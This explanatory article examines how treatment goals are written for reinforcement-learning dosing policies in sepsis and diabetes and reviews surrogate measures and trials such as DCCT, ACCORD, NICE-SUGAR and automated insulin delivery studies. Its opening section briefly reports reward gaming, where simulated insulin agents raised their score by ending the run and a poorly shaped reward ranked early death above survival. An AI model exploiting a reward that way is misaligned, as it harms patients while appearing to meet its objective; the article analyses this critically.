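Many later systems add rewards during treatment. *medDreamer* (2025), for example, bases its reward on survival and on changes in blood lactate and the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on SOFA because a reward based only on the final outcome gives little guidance about individual steps.

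Intermediate rewards can accidentally change the goal. Suppose survival earns 100 points, death loses 100, and each step with failing organs subtracts 15. A patient who dies after three such steps scores −145, which is better than the −170 for a patient who survives after 18. Ending the run similarly improved the score for the simulated insulin agents.

Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe a form of intermediate reward that avoids this:

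extra reward = γ × score of next state − score of current state

Here γ is the discount factor, and the score could be an estimated chance of survival. A patient who improves and then relapses gains points and then loses them, so the best policy is the same as with the original reward. Riachi and colleagues note that several published sepsis rewards do not have this form.

One policy, trained with penalties for high and rising SOFA scores, recommended less aggressive care for severe sepsis. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same tendency in a policy rewarded only for survival. This suggests that the main problem was the lack of data on untreated severe cases, which changing the reward would not fix.

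*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards more directly by training the same algorithm on each, using 25,370 intensive care stays. The first counted only survival, the second combined survival with SOFA and lactate, and the third combined survival with a vital-signs score. For the fourth, a language model graded each patient's course from 1 to 5 using discharge summaries, and a neural network learned a reward that reproduced the resulting ranking. On a sample of 150 summaries, the language model agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

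Each of the four policies had its own definition of value, so off-policy evaluation could not rank them. Tan and colleagues instead measured how outcomes changed as doctors' doses departed from each policy. Departures from the discharge-summary policy were about as strongly linked to mortality as departures from the survival-only policy, but more strongly linked to slower recovery from shock and fewer days free of organ support.

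This design resembles the one behind the U-shaped curves, but improves on it by adjusting for severity at the start and by testing a random policy, which showed only weak or inconsistent associations. But patients who deteriorate later receive more drugs, so their treatment moves away from any policy that favors light treatment. Heavier drug use is itself a departure from such a policy, so the finding that departures went with heavier drug use is close to true by definition.

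### Insulin policies and their trials

Researchers have applied the same methods to insulin dosing. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* describes a glucose-control policy for patients with sepsis that might reduce estimated mortality by 6.3%. That estimate warrants the same caution as the AI Clinician's.

Insulin records are also confounded, because people take more insulin with larger meals and when their glucose is high. A model could therefore learn that insulin raises glucose. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, prevent this by requiring predicted glucose to fall with more insulin and rise with more carbohydrate. Their objective function also penalizes low glucose more than high glucose and discourages large changes from the previous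 dose. In ten virtual adults with regular meals, time in range was 90.1%, compared with 85.9% with a standard dose calculator. The researchers also checked the method's recommendations against records from 40 people with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2, but nobody received the recommended doses.

*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) used records from 25 people with type 1 diabetes to build a personal glucose model for each. Its best policy, which recommends insulin or a snack, averaged 85.49% time in range when run in those models. This average depends on people following every recommendation, and any error in a person's model affects both the policy's training and its test.

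Only a trial can show what happens when patients receive the doses a learned policy recommends. *RL-DITR*, a system for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, learned to choose doses by interacting with a patient model, with rewards based on glucose. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial of the system in 16 patients. The primary endpoint, mean daily glucose from finger-prick tests, fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. Glucose often improves when hospital staff adjust insulin daily, so without a control group the trial can't show how much of the fall was due to the algorithm.

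*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) describes a randomized trial that compared another AI dosing system with senior physicians. According to summaries by JoVE and Epocrates, the trial enrolled 149 hospitalized adults with type 2 diabetes, and time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the physicians. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. The system therefore met the trial's standard of being no more than 6 points worse than the physicians, or almost an hour and a half a day. EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?* notes that patients used the system for only five days and already had fairly good glucose control.

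A system can look much better when it is compared with an easier alternative. *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) describes a trial of a University of Virginia algorithm that recommends weekly dose changes in type 2 diabetes. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm and from 50.2% to 55.3% among people who monitored themselves. Beating self-monitoring is useful to patients who have no specialist, but it is easier than matching a senior physician.

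### Survival or the next reading

A reward for survival is sparse, meaning it arrives once, after many decisions. If a patient lives after 13 steps, the reward does not directly show which doses helped. *medR* (2026) calls the result "superstitious learning", since a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. *medR* instead rewards immediate changes in physiology and uses mortality only to judge whether that reward produces good policies.

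A dense reward is given at almost every step, so the algorithm can connect it to particular doses, but it can fail to reflect later harm. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used data from 47,144 intensive care stays to train one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Closer agreement between doctors' doses and either policy was associated with less pain. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was also associated with higher mortality (a correlation of 0.119), while closer agreement with the joint policy was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). The pain-only policy gave more opioids to patients with more existing illnesses, while the joint policy gave them less. These modest correlations come from observational data, so they don't prove that either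 policy would change the death rate, but pain scores alone would not have shown the difference in mortality.

Survival is also an incomplete goal. In the 2026 essay *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues argue that sepsis is sometimes the natural end of a life, and that data labeling every death a failure push algorithms toward more aggressive treatment. The AI Clinician received the same 100 points whether a patient went home well or survived severely disabled.

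How quickly a treatment acts also determines what a dense reward can capture. Vasopressors raise blood pressure almost at once, so the next reading reflects the dose, even though it may be a poor guide to survival. Insulin acts much more slowly, so the next five-minute reading carries almost no information about the dose, and the reward has to include glucose readings over several hours. Blindness and kidney failure come after many thousands of doses, so an insulin policy can't realistically learn from them, and its designers have to use glucose as a proxy.

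## Long-term trials and cohorts: do glucose measures track health?

To test whether treatments that lower glucose also prevent blindness and kidney failure, researchers need to randomly assign people to higher or lower glucose targets and then follow them, ideally for years. Such trials in type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes and intensive care have produced sharply different results.

### The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial

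Between 1983 and 1989, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) randomly assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to conventional or intensive treatment. It followed them for an average of 6.5 years. In effect, the trial compared two written goals, which *Body-weight variability and risk of cardiovascular outcomes* sets out. Conventional treatment aimed for no symptoms of high glucose, normal growth and weight, and no severe or frequent lows. Intensive treatment aimed for glucose as close to the nondiabetic range as was safe. The conventional group took one or two insulin injections a day, while the intensive group took at least three or used a pump.

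HbA1c averaged 9.1% with conventional treatment and 7.1% with intensive treatment, according to *Practical steps to improving the management of type 1 diabetes*. Intensive treatment cut new cases of retinopathy (damage to the blood vessels of the retina) by 76%, the worsening of existing cases by 54%, kidney damage by 54%, and nerve damage by 60%. In an analysis of two type 1 diabetes trials, summarized in *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about diabetic retinopathy?*, small-vessel complications developed in 6.2% of people under tight control and 23.2% under conventional control, so tight control prevented these complications in about one person in six.

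Severe hypoglycemia was two to three times as common with intensive treatment as with conventional treatment. Even so, the trial strongly supports using a laboratory number as a goal. Patients in the conventional group could feel well and meet all their treatment goals while their eyes deteriorated, because early retinopathy causes no symptoms.

After the trial, its staff encouraged everyone to adopt intensive treatment, and 96% of the surviving participants joined an observational follow-up called EDIC. *Vascular memory* reports that the two groups' HbA1c converged, with a difference of only 0.1 percentage points by year 11. *Action on diabetic macular oedema* reports that the original intensive group still had a 53–56% lower hazard of further retinopathy progression. That group also had 42% fewer cardiovascular events, a benefit the trial had been too short to show. Two people with the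 same HbA1c today can therefore have different risks, depending on their glucose a decade ago.

In statistical analyses, the difference in HbA1c accounted for more than 90% of the benefit. This is good evidence that the protection came from lower glucose, though the trial did not randomize HbA1c separately from the rest of the treatment. The participants were also unusually healthy. They were 13 to 39 years old, and *Cardiometabolic Risk Factors and Incident Cardiovascular Disease Events in Women vs Men* notes that the trial excluded anyone with a history of cardiovascular disease, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats.

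### ACCORD and lower targets in type 2 diabetes

The ACCORD trial tested a lower target in older and sicker people. It enrolled more than 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of cardiovascular disease. Their average age was 62, and 35% had already had a cardiovascular event. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, and the standard group for 7.0–7.9%. According to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*, the investigators stopped the glucose comparison about two years early because 257 people (about 5%) had died in the intensive group, compared with 203 (about 4%) in the standard group.

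According to *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality*, intensive treatment reduced small-vessel disease in ACCORD and two similar trials, ADVANCE and VADT. In ACCORD, the intensively treated group had lower HbA1c and less small-vessel disease, but also more deaths. Whether HbA1c was a good proxy depends on whether it was supposed to represent small-vessel disease or survival.

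Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the deaths.

Hypoglycemia is the most obvious candidate. Lows that required medical assistance affected 10.5% of the intensive group and 3.5% of the standard group, and severe lows can disturb the heart's rhythm. But *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* reports that among people who had a severe low, annual mortality was higher in the standard group, possibly because people who have severe lows under relaxed treatment are more likely to be frail already. A simple account also fits poorly with VADT, where 21.2% of the intensive group had a serious event related to hypoglycemia, according to *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*, but the rise in deaths was not statistically significant.

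**Drug choice** could also matter. The intensive group used more metformin, more drugs that stimulate insulin release, and more glitazones, which can cause fluid retention. More of its members also gained over 10 kilograms. ACCORD randomized participants to an HbA1c target but let clinicians choose the drugs, so it cannot separate the effect of a lower HbA1c from the effects of the drugs used.

The speed of the HbA1c reduction is a third possible explanation. Median HbA1c in the intensive group fell from 8.1% to 6.7% within four months. ADVANCE reached a similar final level more gradually and found no increase in deaths, but its participants and drugs were also different.

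Patients whose HbA1c did not fall may account for much of the excess deaths under ACCORD's intensive strategy. In a 2010 reanalysis of the trial data, Matthew Riddle and colleagues found that this strategy appeared more dangerous than the standard one only among people whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%. Average HbA1c during treatment also predicted death better than the size of the first-year fall did, which suggests that rapid lowering was not the main cause. Clinicians following a target below 6% are supposed to keep adding drugs for as long as HbA1c stays high, so the patients who respond least get the most treatment.

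The last explanation seems the most consistent with the data, but it rests on comparing people who responded to treatment with people who did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Cardiac implications of hypoglycaemia in patients with diabetes* notes that the investigators never established the cause. The wider evidence gives little reason to dismiss the result as a fluke of one trial. *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?*, a meta-analysis of randomized trials, found that it is not. Possible reasons it gives include that patients now start with lower HbA1c and that many take statins and other drugs that protect the heart, which leaves less benefit to gain from lowering glucose.

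### Tight control in intensive care

Severe illness raises glucose even in people without diabetes. Doctors long tolerated this as a normal response to stress, until Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues in Leuven, Belgium, published a trial in 2001. They split 1,548 patients, most of them recovering from surgery, into two groups. One group received insulin to keep glucose at or below 110 mg/dL, and the other received it only when glucose rose above about 200. *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* reports 34% fewer hospital deaths and 46% fewer bloodstream infections with the lower target. The patients' risk of death also rose steadily with glucose, even after adjusting for insulin dose and severity of illness. Professional organizations soon recommended tight control for intensive care in general.

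The Leuven group's next trial, in 1,200 medical patients, found no overall difference in mortality. According to the American Thoracic Society's *Intensive insulin therapy*, patients who stayed less than three days died more often under tight control, while those who stayed longer died less often. Because nobody knows at admission exactly how long a patient will stay, doctors could not simply limit tight control to the patients who would benefit.

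The NICE-SUGAR trial then tested the idea in 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, compared a glucose target of 81–108 mg/dL with a target of 180 mg/dL or less. After 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of the conventional group. This is one extra death for every 38 patients given tight control. Treatment had lasted a median of about four days. At 28 days, the difference in deaths was smaller and not statistically significant, so a trial with shorter follow-up could have missed the harm.

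Severe hypoglycemia, defined here as 40 mg/dL or less, affected 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the comparison group. The tight-control group had 191 more patients with severe hypoglycemia and 78 more deaths. The severe lows could explain all the extra deaths only if they killed about four in ten of those additional patients. Finfer and colleagues recorded no long-term consequences of the lows, so other causes probably contributed. Patients under tight control also received three times as much insulin, and a larger share of their deaths were cardiovascular. The investigators could not tell whether the harm came from lower glucose, more insulin, the lows or something else. They describe a trial that targets a risk factor as a test of "a complex strategy" with effects beyond that risk factor.

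Feeding is one part of that strategy. Critical Care Reviews' *Leuven 1* notes that patients in surgical intensive care often received a lot of glucose early on. In the 2001 trial, much of it went into a vein, and insulin may have helped those patients partly by undoing the effects of the feeding. In NICE-SUGAR, about 70% of calories went into the gut, so insulin may have had less damage from feeding to undo.

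The Leuven group tested this in TGC-fast, a trial published in 2023 in which no patient received early intravenous feeding. Among 9,230 patients, 10.5% died within 90 days under tight glucose control and 10.1% under a looser goal, a difference that chance could easily explain. UZ Leuven's *First week without IV feed on intensive care* (2023) concludes that adjusting glucose with insulin is less necessary when patients do not receive early intravenous feeding.

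| Trial | Lower target (mg/dL) | Feeding | Deaths with the lower target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2001 | 80–110 | Early glucose and feeding, much of it intravenous | 34% lower in hospital |
| NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | 81–108 | Mostly into the gut | 27.5%, against 24.9% |
| TGC-fast, 2023 | 80–110 | No intravenous feeding in the first week | 10.5%, against 10.1% |

Trials with nearly the same glucose target variously found fewer deaths, more deaths or no clear difference. Differences in feeding may help explain this, but *Nutrition Support and Tight Glucose Control in Critically Ill Children* (Srinivasan, 2018) also lists differences in patients, protocols, glucose measurement and staff expertise. The comparison groups differed too, with average glucose of 144 mg/dL in NICE-SUGAR and 150–160 mg/dL in Leuven. Because NICE-SUGAR did not compare its target with very high glucose, it does not show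 that such levels are harmless.

Software can make a glucose target easier to reach even if the target doesn't improve patients' health. In *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, a trial of 1,550 patients, an algorithm that guided insulin dosing scored 10.8 on an index of deviations from the chosen range, where lower is better, and trained nurses scored 17.1. TGC-fast used software from the same family for its tight-control group. The software largely prevented the severe lows that had made tight control so risky in NICE-SUGAR, with a rate of about 1%, but patients did not live longer.

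### Time in range and complications

No comparable trial has randomly assigned people to different amounts of time in range and then counted complications. The closest substitute is data from the DCCT, whose participants measured their glucose by finger-prick seven times on one day every three months. *Validation of Time in Range as an Outcome Measure for Diabetes Clinical Trials* (Beck et al., 2019) used these measurements to estimate time in range. For each 10 percentage points less time in range, the hazard of retinopathy progression was 64% higher, and that of microalbuminuria, an early sign of kidney damage, was 40% higher.

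The association is strong considering how crude the data were. Over 6.5 years, a participant would have supplied about 180 readings, fewer than a CGM takes in a day. But average glucose from the same finger-pricks predicted complications about as well, so the analysis does not show that time in range adds to average glucose as a predictor of eye and kidney complications. It also provides little evidence about the effects of time spent with low glucose, because the readings were so few and most were taken while people were awake.

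Later studies have used CGM data. Stimson, Crane and colleagues (2025), in *CGM‐derived average glucose is more strongly associated with microvascular complications than HbA1c*, compared 9,023 pairs of CGM and HbA1c results from 2,721 adults with type 1 diabetes. Average glucose from 14 days of CGM was more closely related to retinopathy and microalbuminuria than HbA1c was. HbA1c was higher than expected in women and older people, suggesting that the test can misstate some patients' glucose. However, the study looked at complications that people already had, and glucose levels over two weeks cannot have caused damage that began years earlier.

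Reviews broadly support a link between time in range and health outcomes. *Preventing and Managing Vascular Complications in Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes* cites a systematic review that tied time in range to small-vessel disease, cardiovascular disease and death. For type 2 diabetes, *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* describes a review of 11 studies with 13,987 people, though not every study found the link. Complications are rare in young people, so *Association of Time in Range and Time in Tight Range*, a 2026 study, instead related both measures to cholesterol and blood pressure, which are also proxies for health outcomes.

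*Early Worsening of Diabetic Retinopathy Following Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop/Automated Insulin Delivery* (Anson, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the most relevant cohort, which followed people with type 1 diabetes in Spain for an average of 4.9 years. Of the people who had no retinopathy at the start, 6.1% of AID users developed it, compared with 18.9% of those who injected insulin. The comparison is encouraging because it measures eye disease itself in people using a controller. But patients and doctors chose the treatment, so AID users may differ from people who inject insulin in income, motivation or access to specialists.

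### Raising time in range by different means

The same problem affects every correlation across patients. Someone with a stable job, good insurance and a regular routine may find it easier to keep their glucose in range and may also get blood pressure treatment and eye examinations. Their eyes would then be healthier than average even if time in range had no effect of its own.

Even if high glucose causes all of the damage, the benefit of raising time in range depends on how a treatment does it. Consider a hypothetical patient who starts at 60%:

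| | In range | Above 180 | Below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Takes mealtime insulin earlier | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Takes more insulin all day | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Both changes add 10 points. The second leaves the patient with low glucose for almost two and a half hours a day, but it would probably lower HbA1c more than the first, so an HbA1c test would not reveal the problem. Cohort studies would be little help either, because few patients and doctors would tolerate that much low glucose. The correlation comes from the treatments people ordinarily choose, and a controller that optimizes only time in range may arrive at different ones, as happened with the simulated agent that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on cost.

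In the 2001 intensive care trial, for example, lower glucose was associated with lower mortality down to the normal range, after adjustment for how ill patients were. But in NICE-SUGAR, which used a similar target in a different setting, treating patients to bring their glucose toward that range increased mortality.

### Early worsening of retinopathy

Lowering blood glucose quickly can temporarily harm the eyes, which the treatment is meant to protect. In the DCCT, retinopathy worsened within the first year in 13.1% of the intensive group, compared with 7.6% of the conventional group. *Mechanism of worsening diabetic retinopathy with rapid lowering of blood glucose* reports that the effect had reversed by 18 months and that no case led to serious vision loss. *Role of Systemic Factors in Improving the Prognosis of Diabetic Retinal Disease* reports that the people most at risk started with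 a high HbA1c, had it fall by more than 2 percentage points, or already had more severe retinopathy. A trial that ended after a year and counted only eye damage could have made intensive treatment look harmful.

AID can lower glucose at least as fast. Anson and colleagues found eight studies of retinopathy after people started using AID, covering 1,487 people, 860 of them AID users. In studies that examined eyes within 12 months, retinopathy worsened in between 8.9% and 26.5% of users. These figures are hard to interpret because the studies defined worsening differently and most had no comparison group. In one study, the retinopathy grade worsened in 18% of people and improved in 17%, so some of the apparent harm may be ordinary fluctuation or inconsistent grading. Only one of the three studies with a comparison group found more worsening among AID users, and that difference could easily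 be due to chance.

A few individual cases are more worrying. In a study of 32 people examined after three months, retinopathy had worsened in four, all of whom already had it, and two needed treatment. Another patient's estimated HbA1c fell from 11.6% to 8.5% within two months, and the patient needed laser treatment. Both happened even though the patient was using exercise mode, which has a higher glucose target. *Worsening of diabetic retinopathy with initiation of an automated insulin delivery system*, a 2026 case report, describes a similar course over six months and notes that nobody knows whether a slower improvement would be safer.

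Larger falls in HbA1c did not consistently predict worsening retinopathy among AID users, although they had in the DCCT. AID may change the risk because it also reduces glucose swings and lows, or the studies may have been too small to detect the link found in the DCCT. No randomized trial of AID has included eye damage as a planned outcome, and many of the main trials excluded people with advanced retinopathy.

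None of the objective functions described earlier contains a term for how fast average glucose falls over months. Zone MPC penalizes a rapid rise over minutes, but a controller that lowers HbA1c from 11% to 7% in eight weeks scores better than one that takes a year. A doctor could start with a higher target and lower it in stages, though the patient would spend more time with high glucose. Until a trial compares the two approaches, eye examinations before starting AID and again within the first year are the better-supported precaution.

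### Conditions for trusting a glucose measure

The evidence that HbA1c tracks eye, kidney and nerve damage is strongest in young people with type 1 diabetes and no cardiovascular disease. CMS's *Clinical Endpoints Review, Executive Summary* notes that the FDA accepts HbA1c as a surrogate for the risk of small-vessel complications. The ACCORD trial gives reason to doubt that lowering HbA1c will necessarily prolong the life of a 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and heart disease.

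The DCCT compared an HbA1c of about 9% with one of about 7%. It provides much less evidence about going from 7% to 6%, where fewer complications remain to prevent and an insulin dosing error is more likely to cause hypoglycemia. It also provides less evidence about replacing a target range of 70–180 mg/dL with 70–140. An increase from 40% to 65% time in range is much closer to the change the DCCT tested than an increase from 80% to 90%.

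Lowering glucose quickly can worsen retinopathy at first. For most people with healthy eyes, the long-term benefit of lower glucose outweighs this risk. But for someone with advanced retinopathy and an HbA1c of 11%, glucose measures can improve during the first year while their sight is in danger.

The DCCT's evidence applies most safely to treatments that reduce high glucose without adding lows or other harms. AID has an advantage over the injections of the 1980s because it can lower both average glucose and time below range. When time in range rises this way, there is good reason to expect fewer complications, provided the patient resembles those in the DCCT. The same gain needs its own trial if it comes with more lows, or from adding one drug after another in a patient who is not responding.

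## Randomized trials of automated insulin delivery

Randomized trials can test whether AID raises time in range without causing more low blood sugar. Because participants are assigned at random, the groups should differ only in their treatment and in what comes with it, such as training and extra contact with staff. Most trials compare a controller with no controller, though, so they test automation as a whole and provide little evidence on whether a different target or different weights would have worked better.

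### The main trials

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led the pivotal trial of Control-IQ. They randomly assigned 112 people with type 1 diabetes to the system and 56 to a pump and CGM without automation, and followed everyone for six months. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) tested the iLet in 326 people aged 6 to 79. The user enters only body weight to start the iLet and cannot change its doses. Its glucose target is 120 mg/dL, which the user can raise or lower by 10. The comparison group kept their usual treatment, which for 30% was a hybrid closed-loop system, so the iLet was compared with a stronger alternative than Control-IQ was.

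The CREATE trial tested the open-source OpenAPS algorithm. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 97 children and adults to a phone app running the algorithm or to a pump and continuous glucose monitor without automation. They measured time in range over the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

In 2025, Yogish Kudva and colleagues published a trial of Control-IQ in 319 adults with type 2 diabetes who used insulin. The comparison group kept their usual way of taking insulin and received a CGM.

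In the table, the AID group's result comes first and the comparison group's second. The severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis rows count events.

| | Control-IQ | iLet | CREATE | Control-IQ, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 112 / 56 | 219 / 107 | 44 / 53 | 319 in total |
| Length | 26 weeks | 13 weeks | 24 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Time in range | 71% / 59% | 65% / 54% | 71% / 55% | 64% / 52% |
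| Time below 70 | 1.6% / 2.3% | 1.8% / 1.8% | No overall increase | Low in both |
| HbA1c | 7.1% / 7.4% | 7.3% / 7.7% | – | 7.3% / 7.7% |
| Severe hypoglycemia | 0 / 0 | 10 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – |

Ranking controllers by their gains in separate trials is unreliable. After adjustment for differences at the start, time in range was 11 percentage points (2.6 hours a day) higher with both Control-IQ and the iLet than in their comparison groups, but HbA1c was 0.3 points lower with Control-IQ and 0.5 points lower with the iLet. People in the iLet trial started with higher glucose, and Russell and colleagues found larger effects in those who started highest. CREATE's adjusted gain of 14 points in time in range came partly from a 3-point fall in its comparison group.

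Trials without meal announcements have been smaller. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* describes the design of one, CLEAR, in which 26 adults with type 1 diabetes and an HbA1c of at least 8% used CamAPS HX for eight weeks and their usual pump for another eight, in random order. Time in range averaged 50% with CamAPS HX and 36% with the usual pump. The improvement was as large as in the hybrid trials, but glucose was still out of range half the time. These adults started with poor control, and unannounced meals are harder to cover.

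Across trials, the evidence is stronger for a reduction in high blood sugar than for a reduction in low blood sugar. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomized trials and found that time in range was 11.75 percentage points higher and HbA1c was 0.38 percentage points lower. Daytime readings below 70 mg/dL fell by 0.22 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

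### How trials rank their goals

A trial also has a written goal, and investigators in effect rank their endpoints by the order in which they test them. Brown and colleagues tested time in range first, followed by time above 180, average glucose, HbA1c, time below 70 and time below 54. Under their rules, formal testing would have ended at the first failure, so if a system hadn't reduced HbA1c, they could not have formally tested whether it prevented lows.

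Russell and colleagues tested HbA1c first and the percentage of time with glucose below 54 mg/dL second. On the second measure, the iLet only had to be less than one percentage point worse than the comparison group, a margin five times that group's typical 0.2%.

A trial published in December 2025, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, based its primary endpoint on each person's starting HbA1c. The endpoint was the change in HbA1c for people who started above 8.0% and time below 70 mg/dL for everyone else. Compared with injections, a MiniMed 670G or 770G system lowered HbA1c by 0.7 points in the first group and time below 70 by 4.8 points, or 69 minutes a day, in the second. Some people in the injection groups had no CGM to warn them of lows, so the sensor may account for part of the benefit. The design still has a clear advantage over a single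 endpoint because it tests each group on its most pressing problem.

### Why rare harms escape

Suppose severe hypoglycemia happens 10 times per 100 person-years. A trial that follows 100 people for half a year covers 50 person-years and should record about five events. Roughly a quarter of such trials would record at most two events or at least eight by chance alone.

An approximate formula gives the follow-up needed to tell two event rates apart:

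person-years per group = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates per person in the two groups. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a controller doubled the rate from 0.10 to 0.20, each group would need about 236 person-years, or about 470 people followed for six months.

| Rate without the controller, per 100 person-years | Rate with it | People needed per group for six months |
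|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 470 |
| 10 | 5 | 940 |
| 2 | 1 | 4,700 |

A trial needs far fewer people to detect a difference in time in range than to compare rates of severe hypoglycemia. Brown and colleagues calculated that 123 people would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 percentage points in time in range. They enrolled 168 to learn more about safety, but that was still far too few to compare rates of severe hypoglycemia.

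Even when a trial records no events, the true rate could be as high as about 3 divided by the person-years of follow-up, with 95% confidence. The Control-IQ group had no severe lows in about 56 person-years, so its true rate could be as high as about 5 per 100 person-years. The CREATE group had none in about 20 person-years, so its true rate could be as high as about 15 per 100 person-years.

The iLet trial recorded too few severe lows to compare their rates precisely. There were 10 with the iLet and 3 with usual care, or 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years, and the difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from these counts puts the true rate with the iLet anywhere from under half to about nine times the rate with usual care. Russell and colleagues note that both rates were below the 24.1 recorded in a large American registry, but this is limited reassurance because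 people who join trials may differ from those in a registry. Time below 54 mg/dL was almost identical in the two groups, but an average over thousands of hours can hide a few dangerous nights. The trial shows that the iLet lowers HbA1c, but its effect on severe hypoglycemia remains unknown.

Counts of milder harms depend on which group has to report them. Investigators recorded 214 episodes of high glucose, with or without raised ketones (the acids behind ketoacidosis), in the iLet group and 2 in the comparison group. The protocol required reports of failed infusion sets only from the iLet group, which was also the only group to receive ketone meters from the trial. In CGM data, which were collected the same way in both groups, the iLet group typically spent less time above 250 mg/dL than the comparison group (8.5% versus 14.9%).

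Some failures are unrelated to the controller's goal. During the Control-IQ trial, the investigators found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give an unintended dose when delivery restarted. They switched off the automation for 33 people for up to four weeks. Nobody had a serious adverse event, but a rarer error could easily have gone unnoticed in a trial of this size.

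### Changing the goal of one algorithm

A few studies varied the target or the aggressiveness of the dosing, which tests the written goal more directly. The preliminary Omnipod 5 study, in which time in range didn't rise steadily as the target fell, gives clearer results for the night, when people aren't eating. Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues (2021), in *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, report these overnight averages:

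| Target (mg/dL) | Children's overnight glucose | Adolescents' and adults' overnight glucose |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 152 | 149 |
| 150 | 181 | 168 |

With the target 40 mg/dL higher, overnight glucose was 29 mg/dL higher in children and 19 mg/dL higher in the older group. These differences probably don't isolate the effect of the target, because participants chose the 110 setting themselves, while the study required everyone to try 130, 140 and 150 in a fixed order. Everyone also used the 130 setting with their first pump, when the algorithm is designed to dose conservatively until it has enough data to estimate the user's needs.

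*Glycemic outcomes of use of CLC versus plgs in type 1 diabetes* describes a cleaner experiment, in which investigators randomly assigned 109 people who had used Control-IQ for six months either to continue (54 people) or to switch to Basal-IQ (55 people). Basal-IQ suspends insulin when it predicts a low but doesn't add insulin for a high, so the switch in effect removed the goal of treating highs and kept the goal of preventing lows. Over the next three months, time in range was about 6 percentage points higher in the group that kept Control-IQ, while time below 54 mg/dL was similar. Treating highs automatically therefore caused little or no increase in serious lows, at least as measured by a CGM.

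The MiniMed 670G aims for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL, while the newer 780G can aim for 100 and also gives automatic correction doses. In a trial that Lakshman and colleagues summarize, 113 adolescents and young adults used both systems in random order. With the 780G, their time above 180 mg/dL was 3 percentage points lower, and they spent no more time with low glucose. Because the systems differ in both target and correction doses, the trial cannot show which change helped.

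Researchers in Montreal made their algorithm less aggressive for its first unsupervised use at home. Haidar, Legault and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, gave 36 adults 12 days with this cautious version and 12 days with their own pump and a CGM. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.5% to 1.6%, and time in range rose from 61% to 69%. Average glucose was 158 mg/dL with the controller and 166 mg/dL without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody in the trial used the more aggressive version, so the effect of the extra caution is unknown.

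Control-IQ lowers its glucose target overnight as morning approaches. At 5 a.m. in the pivotal trial, glucose averaged 139 mg/dL with Control-IQ and 166 in the comparison group. Night-time readings below 70 were also less common with Control-IQ (1.4% vs. 2.4%). A lower target seems to carry little risk when the person is asleep and the controller can stop insulin early, but it could be more dangerous after a large meal or a long run.

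In the earlier dosing example, a larger dose reduced highs but caused more lows. None of these studies found a clear increase in lows with a lower target or stronger corrections. The results differ because a real controller can cut insulin every few minutes when its forecast turns out to be wrong. However, the studies don't support lowering targets indefinitely, because they only covered targets of 100 and above and were too small to measure severe hypoglycemia.

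### Pregnancy

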